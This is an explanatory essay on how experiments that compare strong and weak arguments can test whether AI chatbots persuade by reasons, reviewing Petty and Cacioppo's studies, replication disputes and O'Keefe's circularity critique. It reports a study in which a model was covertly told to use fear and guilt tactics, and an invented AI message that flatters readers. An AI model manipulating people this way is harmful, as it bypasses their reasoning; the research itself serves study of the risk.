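# Strong and weak arguments as a test of whether AI persuades by reasons

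## How varying argument quality tests for persuasion by reasons

Social psychologists have a standard experiment for finding out whether a message changes minds through the reasons it gives. They write two messages that argue for the same position, one with good support and one with poor support, show them to different people, and compare those people's opinions afterward. The design goes back to the 1970s. Researchers can now also use it to test large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots, which can argue for almost any position on request and do so well enough to change people's opinions.

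How far language models move people's attitudes is fairly well documented. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes what is probably the largest public study so far. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The participants' attitudes moved about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. That average doesn't show whether the chatbots persuaded people with good arguments or by sounding sure of themselves. Finding out whether the reasons persuaded them requires a different measure.

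### Rational persuasion and manipulation

For Simon, persuasion means changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them instead. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses "persuasion" more broadly, for any influence on a belief or action that the target could in theory resist. Within this, it distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The broader sense is more useful for experiments, because an experimenter who sees an opinion change does not yet know which kind of influence changed it.

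El-Sayed and colleagues, following the ethicist Blumenthal-Barby, distinguish two ways in which manipulation gets round a person's reasoning. It can bypass reason, so that the person never consciously evaluates the influence, or it can counter reason by stirring an emotion or desire that the person is aware of and that pulls against their considered judgement. A chatbot that shames someone into agreement would be countering reason.

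Ethicists usually hold that offering someone reasons respects their capacity to reason, while manipulating them wrongs them even if they end up with a sensible opinion and suffer no further harm. El-Sayed and colleagues accordingly distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Either can occur without the other. Someone may use good reasons to persuade a carer to give a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A fitness coach may shame a client into exercise that does the client good. The process that changed someone's mind therefore can't be identified from the size of the change or its consequences.

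The same fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also makes remarks about the client's body, perhaps at the same time. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice. They also do not count sound arguments as rational persuasion when the listener cannot follow the language or technical vocabulary, and call this manipulation masked as rational persuasion. Whether a text persuades rationally therefore depends partly on whether its reader can follow it.

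The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) collects philosophers' difficulties with the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, the idea fits subliminal advertising (at least as popularly imagined) and little else. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure leave the victim able to deliberate, yet most people would still call them manipulative. If "bypassing reason" covers every influence that is not strictly rational, it includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, and also dressing up for a job interview. Some recent accounts drop bypassing altogether. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and allows that the target's rational powers may be working normally. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentional interference with a person's efforts to respond adequately to the reasons they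 have. On accounts like these, the thing to look for is a connection between the quality of the reasons and what the person ends up thinking, which an experimenter can test.

### Reason-responsiveness as a counterfactual

A person's change of mind is *reason-responsive* if worse reasons would have changed their mind less, or not at all. Suppose a woman who opposed a new tram line comes to support it after a chatbot tells her that it will cut twenty minutes from her journey to work. If she would have changed her mind just as much on being told only that the trams would be a pleasant shade of green, her change of mind did not depend on the time saved, even if that was a good reason and she sincerely cites it afterwards.

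The definition describes the listener's change of mind, whereas manipulation is something the speaker does, and a single conversation can involve both. Iago, the Encyclopedia's example of a manipulator, tricks Othello into unwarranted suspicion, partly by supplying apparent proof. Othello asks for proof and grows more certain as he gets it, so his change of mind responds to reasons even though the reasons are fake. A finding of reason-responsiveness is evidence only against influence that would have worked whatever the reasons were.

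Nobody can observe the counterfactual in a single person, because the woman who has heard about the twenty minutes cannot go back and hear about the paintwork instead. One substitute is to read the transcript of what the AI said. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of language models in everyday conversations, classified the techniques that models and people use to persuade. The models relied mostly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while the human writers leaned towards emotion, social testimony and pressure to conform. These findings describe the messages but don't show how readers responded to them. A reader may have skimmed the evidence and been swayed by its calm, orderly presentation.

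*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the content of a conversation can be only loosely related to its effect. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. For some participants, they also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics; for others, they omitted that instruction and told it not to deceive. A language model acting as judge found tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt in 30.3% of the model's responses on public policy with the instruction and 8.8% without it. But in the cases where talking to the model changed more minds on public policy than reading one-sided information cards did, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of conversation. This does not establish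 that there was no difference, and on investment choices the instruction did strengthen more people's beliefs. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy because the changes of mind it counts may come from both manipulative and non-manipulative elements.

They also write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny, a condition close to the counterfactual. Evidence too poor to withstand that scrutiny should then fail to persuade, and an experimenter can check this by presenting such evidence.

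### From the counterfactual to an experiment

The experimenter prepares a *strong version* and a *weak version* of a message. Both argue for the same position, and they should differ only in *argument quality*, meaning how good the support is that the message gives for that position. Chance decides who reads which, and a control group reads neither. Because chance did the sorting, the groups are alike on average in everything else, such as their politics or how tired they were that day. The people who read the weak version can therefore stand in for the people who read the strong one, as they would have been had their reasons been worse. Two quantities come out of the comparison:

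- *Persuasive effect*: average opinion after a message, minus average opinion in the control group.
- *Quality effect*: the persuasive effect of the strong version, minus the persuasive effect of the weak version.

Randomisation controls for differences between readers but not for unintended differences between the messages. If the strong version is also longer or more confident, or names a more impressive source, the measured effect of argument quality will include the effects of those features. Writing two messages that differ only in the quality of their reasons is difficult, and the original experimenters relied on pretesting their arguments on other people.

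The definition of reason-responsiveness also applies to one person's change of mind, while the quality effect is a difference between group averages. A three-point difference could mean that every reader of the strong version moved three points further than they would have with the weak one, or that one reader in ten moved thirty points further and the version made no difference to the rest.

### The elaboration likelihood model

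The experiment is based on the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), which the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in 1981. *Elaboration* is the amount of thought a reader gives to the content of a message. When people are both motivated and able to think about a message, they weigh its arguments, and their opinions follow the favourable or unfavourable thoughts that the arguments prompt. Petty and Cacioppo called this the central route. People who lack the motivation or ability can still change their minds by the peripheral route, in response to *cues*, which are features that can persuade without being a reason for the position, such as a confident tone or an attractive source. Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 exposition, *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, opens with the New Year's Day messages that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev broadcast on each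 other's television that year. Gorbachev's aired while many Americans were watching a parade. According to the model, a viewer distracted by the parade would respond mainly to Gorbachev's manner, while a viewer who cared about arms control would respond to his case against new weapons. The model predicts that as people think more about a message, argument quality affects their opinions more and cues affect them less.

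This is why psychologists have mostly used the quality effect to measure thinking. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, argue that strong and weak messages can affect people differently only if those people attend to the content and think about it. Priester and Petty (1995) tested whether people read more carefully when they doubt a source's honesty by measuring how much argument quality affected readers' attitudes. Quality had a larger effect when the source's trustworthiness was doubtful than when the source was clearly trustworthy. Researchers asking whether an AI persuades by reasons can make the same comparison, but they want to infer that good reasons, as such, moved readers, not just that readers were thinking.

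The model also explains why a message packed with evidence may not persuade through that evidence. Simon reports that in the AI Security Institute's study, prompting the models to fill their answers with information made them more persuasive, while tailoring the answers to each person's attitudes and demographics did little. This doesn't prove that people responded to reasons, because the number of arguments can itself act as a cue. According to Petty and Briñol, people who are not thinking hard may count the arguments and agree more when there are more of them, however poor. Adding weak reasons can therefore make a message more persuasive to these people, while making it less persuasive to people who are thinking hard. A chatbot that produces many facts could be persuading careful readers with the facts or careless ones with the quantity. Telling these apart requires keeping the number of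 claims the same and varying their quality.

### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. An AI system writes two messages in favour of a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre at busy times. Each is 300 words long, makes four arguments and has the same even tone. The strong version's arguments include measured falls in traffic in cities that already have a charge, and a legal commitment to spend the proceeds on buses. The weak version uses arguments such as "drivers will get used to it" and "a neighbouring mayor is in favour". One group reads the strong version, another reads the weak version, and a control group reads nothing about the charge. Everyone then rates their support from 0 to 100, and the groups are large enough that chance differences can be ignored.

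| Group | Average support | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | |
| Weak version | 53 | 53 − 50 = 3 |
| Strong version | 56 | 56 − 50 = 6 |

The quality effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. The control group's average cancels out, since (56 − 50) − (53 − 50) is just 56 − 53, so an experimenter could measure the quality effect without a control group. A control group is still needed to tell whether either version persuaded people. If it had averaged 56, the quality effect would still have been 3 points, but the strong version would have had no effect on average, and the weak version would have moved people 3 points away from the position it argued for.

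Both messages raised support for the charge above the control group's 50. The weak version gave people hardly any reason to support the charge but still raised support by 3 points, so those points probably came from something else, perhaps the AI's composed tone or the mere fact that somebody was making a case. The strong version kept the same tone and length but gave better reasons, and it raised support by another 3 points. The natural reading is that about half of the strong version's effect was a response to reasons, assuming its arguments really were better.

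## The original experiments with strong and weak arguments

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, ran the experiment that many later researchers copied. They expected people with a stake in an issue to respond mainly to a message's arguments, and people without one to respond mainly to its source. Shelly Chaiken had already found evidence for this. She gave people a message with either two or six arguments, from a likeable or a dislikeable source. The number of arguments affected people with a stake in the issue more, and the source affected people without one more. But the number of arguments can persuade people even if they don't think about what the arguments say, so Petty and colleagues kept it constant and varied how good the arguments were.

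### The examination study

The participants were 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who earned extra course credit. The researchers told them that the university's new chancellor was collecting policy recommendations, that a campus radio station might broadcast recordings of them, and that the psychology department was having the recordings rated for broadcast quality. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and heard one recording over headphones. In every recording the same man argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things, which gave eight combinations:

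- *Argument quality.* The man gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones, and the two versions were equally long.
- *Source.* Students read that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor of education, or on a report by a class at a local high school.
- *Personal relevance.* Students read that the changes would begin the following year, when they would still be at the university, or in ten years, when they would not.

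Afterwards the researchers asked for the students' own opinions, on the pretext that these might affect their ratings of the recording. Students rated the examination on scales such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and their agreement with the proposal from 1 to 11. The researchers converted both answers to standard scores and averaged them, so zero is the average participant and one unit is roughly one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary around their average. A control group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18. The table gives the averages for the other eight groups and the quality effect, calculated by subtraction.

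| Personal relevance | Source | Strong version | Weak version | Quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| High | High-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| Low | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Low | High-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

When the examination might apply to them, students who heard the strong version ended up about 0.8 above the control group, whichever source they read about. Students who heard the weak version ended up 0.2 to 0.4 below it, though neither difference was statistically significant. The source hardly mattered, as the commission's name added 0.03 to the strong version and 0.20 to the weak one. When the examination was ten years off, the commission's name added 0.52 to the strong version and 0.89 to the weak one, and the effect of argument quality shrank. Petty and colleagues concluded that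 personal relevance helps determine which route persuasion takes.

For students with a stake, this is fairly good evidence of reason-responsiveness. With worse reasons they did not move towards the proposal at all, on average. The evidence about the other students is less clear than summaries of the study tend to suggest. The quality effect among them was 0.52, which is not small. It was not significant, but with about 18 students in each group the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of that size. They did establish that quality mattered more when relevance was high. The comparisons with the control group are weaker than the comparisons between versions, because the researchers tested the control students about two years after the main experiment, at the suggestion of the journal's reviewers. They did find that opinions on the examination had not shifted significantly since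 a pilot study from the time of the main experiment.

Students remembered more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2), but those who remembered more did not agree more. Petty and colleagues inferred that agreement depended on how students evaluated the arguments. Students also rated how qualified the author was to speak on the topic. Those who heard strong arguments gave him 7.6 out of 11 and those who heard weak ones gave him 4.9, a wider gap than the source labels produced (6.8 against 5.7). It is reasonable to infer competence from a good case, but this means that students who heard the strong arguments also thought the author more qualified, and some of the effect of argument quality may have come from that impression.

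The researchers measured opinions once, using a questionnaire given within minutes of the recording. They therefore couldn't test Petty and Cacioppo's prediction, in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, that opinions people form by thinking about arguments last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than opinions based on cues.

### Sorting arguments by the thoughts they prompt

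Everything in the examination study depends on one set of arguments being better than the other. Petty and Cacioppo left that judgement to other students, in a pretest with roughly these steps:

1. The researchers write a large pool of arguments for the same position, some of them meant to be convincing and some flimsy.
2. A separate group of people, similar to those who will take part in the main experiment, reads the arguments with instructions to think about them, and writes down the thoughts that come to mind.
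3. The researchers count how many of the thoughts favour the proposal and how many oppose it.
4. Arguments that draw mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong version, and arguments that draw mostly unfavourable thoughts go into the weak version.
5. The researchers match the two versions for length and number of arguments, and check that people find them equally easy to follow.

The Missouri team took its arguments, a strong set and a "very weak" set, from an earlier study by Petty, Stephen Harkins and Kipling Williams. In pretest ratings, the two messages did not differ in how complex or how hard to understand or follow they seemed.

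*Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), an analysis of the material by argumentation scholars, reproduces one of the strong arguments in full. The argument cites a five-year study at Duke University, where "the grade point average of undergraduates has increased by 31%" since the examination was introduced, compared with 8% at comparable universities without one. One weak argument that Petty and colleagues mention is that a friend of the author's had to take such an examination and "now had a prestigious academic position". Other weak arguments presented more parental support or greater student anxiety as advantages of the examination.

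A student in the pretest might respond to the Duke figures by thinking that the examination could work at Missouri too, and to the friend's career by thinking that one person proves nothing. The procedure selects weak arguments because they provoke objections like the second. Such arguments are worse than merely unconvincing, because people who think about them are likely to argue against them in their heads, and some may end up liking the proposal less than if they had heard nothing. That would explain why the weak version left the high-relevance students slightly below the control group. A quality effect can therefore combine movement towards the proposal with movement away from it. Of the 1.1 units between strong and weak in the high-relevance groups, the strong version moved students about 0.8 towards the proposal and the weak version moved them about 0.3 away.

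The researchers also took their arguments from the strongest and weakest in the pool. The quality effect would presumably have been smaller if they had compared the best arguments with middling ones. The 1.1 figure therefore depends on the two messages compared as well as the people who heard them, and does not measure how much reasons matter in general.

Critics have called the sorting circular, since it defines a strong argument by the favourable reaction that the argument is then used to predict in the main experiment. The two versions also differed in style as well as reasoning, because the strong one relied on statistics and data and the weak one on quotations, personal opinions and examples. Someone who has learned to associate percentages with serious research might be impressed by the Duke argument without considering whether the examination caused the rise in grades. Critics have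 also pointed out that the strong arguments promised more attractive benefits.

### Three arguments or nine

The examination study kept the number of arguments constant, which removed one cue. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo varied both the number and the quality of the arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, report that people who were apparently relying on rules of thumb agreed more with a message of nine arguments than with a message of three. They suggest that people may come to treat length as a sign of strength if the convincing messages they have met tended to be longer and more detailed than the unconvincing ones.

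In an experiment of this kind, adding weak arguments is more informative than adding strong ones, because more strong arguments should persuade careful and careless audiences alike. If nine weak arguments persuade better than three, the audience is probably responding to the number of arguments rather than their quality.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann reported the same pattern for an advertisement. The arguments for the product had more influence on people who had a reason to care about the purchase, and the people endorsing it had more influence on everyone else.

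### People who like to think

Personal relevance depends on the situation, and an experimenter can assign it. People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called *need for cognition* that psychologists measure with a questionnaire. Someone with a high score should examine a message even when little depends on it. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested this in 1983, again with the examination arguments. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook summary, students with high scores were more positive towards the examination after strong arguments than after weak ones, and the difference in quality affected students with low scores less. Petty and his collaborators later found the same relationship with texts on other topics, such as raising tuition fees and taking vitamin K.

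The effect of argument quality depended on need for cognition, and the reported interaction was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, after excluding the variation due to the other factors in the experiment. An interval this wide is typical of a small study.

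Experimenters can assign people to high or low personal relevance, but they can't assign need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy thinking. High scorers may therefore also differ from low scorers in education, reading skill or familiarity with arguments about university policy. A larger effect of argument quality among high scorers could mean that they thought more about the message, or that they were better at spotting a bad argument.

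### The replication dispute

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the 1983 examination study on a much larger scale, with data from 2,365 students. They mainly wanted to know whether psychological findings vary over the academic year, so they tested ten known effects at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. They left the examination study out of their online sample because it involved deceiving participants about an issue at their own university.

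The interaction did not replicate. Its partial eta squared was 0.00005 (interval 0.000 to 0.002), and it was not statistically significant at any site. The main effect of argument quality did replicate, but it was much smaller, at 0.033 (0.020 to 0.048) compared with 0.59 (0.47 to 0.67) in the original. It was significant at 45% of the sites, and weak arguments did not do significantly better at any site. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an open-science database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

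Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that, judging by the earlier literature, the procedure had limitations. One difference from the original was that Ebersole and colleagues measured need for cognition with only six questions to save time. The original scale had 34, and a later version had 18. The short scale had a reliability of 0.67, so about a third of the variation in its scores was noise. Such noise makes any interaction with the trait look smaller. But by the usual correction it should remove only about a third of the explained variation, so it cannot by itself explain a fall from 0.17 to almost nothing.

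Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested the objections in an experiment. They revised the materials and procedure and compared the new protocol with the one from Many Labs 3. Only the revised protocol produced the original interaction, which suggested that the Many Labs 3 replication had failed because of its method.

Another group, which included several researchers from Many Labs 3, repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*). With the revised protocol they found the interaction again, but it was small, with an f² of 0.025 (interval 0.006 to 0.056). f² is the ratio of the variation an effect explains to the variation left unexplained. The original 0.17 would be an f² of about 0.2, roughly eight times larger. Ebersole and colleagues did not find a reliable difference between the two protocols (p =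 0.135).

The results for the two protocols conflict less than they seem to, because one procedure can give a significant result and another a non-significant one without the procedures differing reliably, particularly when the effect is small. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised protocol, with large samples, for future work. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.025 requires about 315 participants, and the same chance of detecting one of 0.006 requires about 1,300. Most of the early studies had far fewer participants.

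The dispute therefore weakens the model's prediction but does not refute it. People who enjoy thinking probably do respond more to argument quality than other people do, but the difference is slight, and a single experiment can easily miss it.

### How large the quality effect is

The table below lists the estimates, which are partial eta squared except in the last row. The values for the Missouri study were calculated from its published test statistics using the standard formulas, and their intervals are approximate.

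| Study | Participants | Effect of argument quality | Interaction with motivation to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues, 1981 | 145 | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.12), personal relevance |
| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, 1983 | not given here | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.67) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.29), need for cognition |
| Ebersole and colleagues, Many Labs 3 | 2,365 | 0.033 (0.020 to 0.048) | 0.00005 (0.000 to 0.002), need for cognition |
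| Ebersole and colleagues, nine-site repeat | 1,219 | not reported in the summary | f² 0.025 (0.006 to 0.056), need for cognition |

A value of 0.033 means that the average answers to the strong and weak versions differ by a little over a third of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 people who get the strong version respond more favourably than the typical person who gets the weak one. That number would be 50 if quality made no difference. The Missouri value of 0.13 corresponds to a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and the 1983 value to more than two.

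These studies did not all measure the same thing. Ebersole and colleagues report that participants found the stronger arguments "more compelling", which describes what they thought of the arguments rather than the examination. Argument quality affects ratings of arguments more than it affects opinions on the issue, since people can recognise that an argument is poor and still hold the opinion it supports. In the Missouri study, students rated the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones 4.5, and quality accounted for about 0.27 of the variation in those ratings, twice its share of the variation in opinions. If the same ratio held in Many Labs 3, the effect on what students thought of the examination would have been smaller than 0.033.

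Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled experiments on argument quality and found that, overall, they supported the model's prediction that quality makes more difference to people who process the message closely. Pooling reduces the chance error of small samples, but it doesn't correct for the fact that researchers often choose arguments from the extremes of a pretest, and it doesn't fully correct for unsuccessful experiments tending to go unpublished. The pooled average therefore probably overstates the difference in persuasion between two ordinary messages when one is somewhat better argued.

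### Who judges the strength

Pretest ratings of argument strength also depend on who gives them. In a 2026 study in the Journal of Argumentation in Context, Konat, Obrębska, Gajewska and colleagues used methods from the elaboration likelihood model to study what makes arguments seem strong. They gave 395 students arguments that appealed to positive emotions, negative emotions or none, and controlled for the students' mood and personal involvement. Highly involved students rated the arguments stronger, and students rated appeals to positive emotions above the other two kinds. Mood had a less direct influence.

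The researchers found that perceived strength depends partly on the reader's stake and the writer's tone. An argument that seems strong to people a policy will affect may seem middling to others. But the researchers varied emotional tone and not the quality of the support, so their results don't test Petty and Cacioppo's prediction that involvement widens the gap between strong and weak arguments.

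Prior beliefs are a bigger problem on political questions than on a graduation examination, about which students in 1981 probably had no strong party loyalties. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which participants stated their beliefs on eight political topics and then rated arguments about them. They could tell good arguments from bad ones, but whether an argument agreed with their own beliefs affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. A pretest group that mostly favours a policy will therefore tend to have favourable thoughts about almost any argument for it, and a group that opposes the policy will tend to object. An experimenter who wants to test messages on immigration or abortion needs a pretest group whose politics resemble those of the people in the main experiment. Otherwise,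 the two versions may differ much less or much more than the pretest suggested.

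## Is it circular to define quality by pretested persuasion?

Petty and Cacioppo sort arguments in a pretest by the thoughts they prompt, then measure in the main experiment how much the same arguments change opinions. Daniel O'Keefe, an American communication scholar, argued in 1990 that researchers can't learn from such an experiment that strong arguments persuade. His objection becomes more serious when researchers use the method to ask whether an AI system persuaded people by giving them reasons.

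### O'Keefe's objection

The argument goes like this:

1. A strong argument is, by definition, one that draws mostly favourable thoughts from people whom the researchers have told to think about it.
2. When people think about a message, favourable thoughts move their opinions towards its position.
3. So strong arguments persuade people who think about them.
4. This follows from how the researchers chose the arguments, so an experiment that confirms it has discovered nothing.

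According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'*, O'Keefe compared the finding to "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried".

The comparison goes a little too far. Petty and Cacioppo define strength by the thoughts an argument prompts, although O'Keefe writes as if their definition mentioned persuasion. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how those thoughts affect opinions, and it could be false, since people can admire an argument and keep their opinion. The pretest and the experiment also use different people. A closer comparison is a drug that researchers choose because it lowered blood pressure in one group of patients and then give to another group. The second trial could fail, but its success would not show how the drug works.

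O'Keefe also argues that if people who are thinking hard respond equally to the strong and weak versions, researchers will conclude that the arguments did not really differ in strength or that the readers weren't really thinking. They will not conclude that the elaboration likelihood model is wrong. The dispute over Many Labs 3 partly supports him, because Petty and Cacioppo responded to the missing interaction by criticising the procedure. But they named particular faults, and other researchers could test whether correcting them made a difference. A researcher can also guard against the problem by asking for people's thoughts again in the main experiment. If the two versions still draw different thoughts but opinions don't differ, premise 2 has failed, and the choice of arguments doesn't explain the result.

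O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, objected more broadly to defining any message by its effects. Some researchers define a strong fear appeal as a message that frightens people. They can find out whether frightened people follow advice, but not what to write to frighten them. Similarly, someone who asks how to write a strong argument learns only that people should react well to it. O'Keefe thinks the original strong arguments were better than the weak ones, even by ordinary standards of argument, but he objects that the definition leaves out what made them better.

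### Quality as an instrument for detecting thought

The best reply for Petty and his colleagues is that they wanted to know when people think about a message, and never offered a theory of good argument. For their purpose they needed two messages that people react to differently when they think about them. Similarly, a chemist who uses litmus paper has to know that it turns red in acid, but doesn't need a theory of the dye. *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion*, which tries to give a better account of argument quality, describes the usual role of quality in this research as "an expedient methodological tool". O'Keefe himself recognises a type of study in which researchers vary the messages only to produce a difference in people's mental states.

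On this reply, the important finding is the interaction between quality and involvement, which the pretest does not guarantee. The pretest shows how people react when researchers tell them to think, but not whether students who may have to sit an examination think more about the arguments, unprompted, than students who won't. In the Missouri study, quality had a larger effect on the students with a stake. But students facing an extra examination might have resented it so much that they dismissed every argument in its favour, which would have made the quality effect smaller for them. Many Labs 3 found no similar interaction with need for cognition, which is good evidence that this kind of result isn't true by definition.

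However, this reply answers less of the objection than it seems to. The experiments provide evidence on whether personal relevance makes people think. But the claim that argument quality matters more when people think more is much closer to being true by definition, because the researchers chose as strong the arguments that did well among people who were thinking. Psychologists can accept this if they mainly want to know who thinks and when.

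Defining quality by pretested persuasion is harder to accept if the question is whether an AI system persuaded people by reasons. A test of whether people thought about a message can use two versions that differ in anything people notice when they think. To test whether people responded to reasons, the versions have to differ in how well they support the position. Using pretested arguments for this purpose assumes that arguments which draw favourable thoughts from thinking people are better reasons, an assumption Petty and his colleagues didn't need.

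People who think about an argument often notice what is wrong with it, so a group's reactions might be a fallible measure of its quality. This seems to have worked for the examination arguments, but psychologists wrote those by hand, and there were only a few. A language model can write thousands of messages on the same topic, and a researcher who keeps the ones with the best reactions is selecting for anything that produces good reactions. The larger the pool, the more likely it is to contain a message that does well for some reason other than how well it supports its conclusion.

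### A pretest that selects flattery

Suppose an AI system writes several messages in favour of the congestion charge from the earlier example. (The figures are again invented.) One cites measured falls in traffic. Another gives only poor reasons, such as "drivers will get used to it". A third gives the same poor reasons but adds that people who weigh evidence as carefully as the reader does usually support the charge.

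The researcher asks a pretest group to write down their thoughts about the messages. Of the thoughts about the traffic figures, 65% are favourable, compared with 35% for the plain poor message and 75% for the flattering one, which draws comments such as "this makes sense" and "a fair point". Following the procedure, the researcher uses the flattering message as the strong version and the plain one as the weak version. In the main experiment, the control group averages 50, readers of the weak version 53 and readers of the strong version 59. The quality effect is therefore 6 points, two-thirds of the strong version's persuasive effect of 9. The researcher reports that most of the AI's effect was a response to reasons, but both versions gave exactly the same reasons, so none of the 6-point difference can have been a response to reasons.

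A defender of the procedure could object that flattery is a cue, and people who think hard will sometimes see through it. But in the elaboration likelihood model, a feature can have more than one role. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* gives the example of mood, which can act as a cue, as an argument or as a bias on thinking, depending on how much the person thinks. Flattered readers may think as hard as anyone else but judge whatever they find more favorably. If so, the effect of flattery could grow as readers think more, producing the same interaction as a good argument.

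The researcher could also read the thoughts and discard those about the author or about the reader's own good judgement. That would remove "this writer understands people like me" but not "a fair point". The simplest safeguard is for the researcher to notice the flattery and drop the message, as any sensible researcher would. But doing so requires a standard of good argument that doesn't come from the pretest, which is what O'Keefe asked for.

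Some automated methods come close to the mistake in the example. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026), language models score messages for persuasiveness on six strategies, including attacks on someone's reputation, distraction and manipulative wording. Only one of the six, justification, consists of supporting a statement. One version of the method averages the six scores and picks the message with the higher average. This is reasonable for predicting what persuades, but anyone who used the scores to choose a strong version could end up choosing a message for its loaded language.

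### Who takes the pretest and what they report

A pretest is most circular when the same people both judge how convincing a message is and supply the study's result. For instance, a researcher might compare the opinions of readers who found a message convincing with those of readers who didn't. Readers who already agreed with the message will tend to be in the first group, so the two groups' opinions would differ even if the message had changed nobody's mind. Pretesting the message on a separate group removes this problem.

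It still matters what the separate group reports. Researchers could measure its opinions and keep the messages that changed them most. Such a pretest probably predicts later effects well. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a comparison of effects within 317 studies, found that messages that do relatively well at changing attitudes also do relatively well at changing intentions and behaviour. But the pretest is useless as a definition of quality when the question is whether AI persuades by reasons, because "strong" then means only "persuasive", and the main experiment repeats the pretest on new people.

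An easier method is to ask people how persuasive they find a message. In Petty and Cacioppo's full procedure, as O'Keefe describes it, one group first rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness, and a second group then lists its thoughts about messages made up of either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated arguments. The ratings measure *perceived persuasiveness*, while *actual persuasiveness* is a message's effect on opinions, intentions or behaviour. If the two always went together, defining quality by ratings would be as circular as defining it by measured opinion change.

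Ratings of messages are a poor guide to their measured effects. In 2018 O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank by rating and their rank by effect was −0.05, practically zero.

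Other evidence seems to contradict this. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 cases and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, which they took as support for pretesting with ratings. O'Keefe answers that this correlation compares people, while a pretest has to compare messages. The following invented data, modeled on his example, show how the two comparisons can give different results. Three people read message A and three others read message B. Each rates the message and then gives an opinion on the issue, both from 0 to 100.

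| Message | Ratings | Opinions | Average rating | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 70, 50 | 85, 65, 45 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 85, 65, 45 | 90, 70, 50 | 65 | 70 |

Across the six people, ratings and opinions correlate at about 0.95, because people who rate a message highly also tend to hold a favourable opinion. But message A has the higher average rating and message B the higher average opinion, so a researcher who went by the ratings would pick the wrong message. O'Keefe treated the correlation between people as relevant evidence in his 2018 review, but later called that reasoning simply wrong.

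He also suggests why the correlation between people is usually positive. A smoker who already plans to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and then quit, while a committed smoker finds it stupid and carries on, even if the advertisement influenced neither of them. The ratings would then reflect the raters more than the message. This fits the experiment on political arguments, in which people's own beliefs affected their ratings more than the arguments' quality did.

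Some would dispute that ratings reveal so little about messages. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two sets of survey data on fear appeals, from 202 and 204 people, and the results favoured the view that finding a message effective helps persuade people. But even if a reader's judgement of a message affects whether it persuades them, ratings may still put two similar messages in the wrong order.

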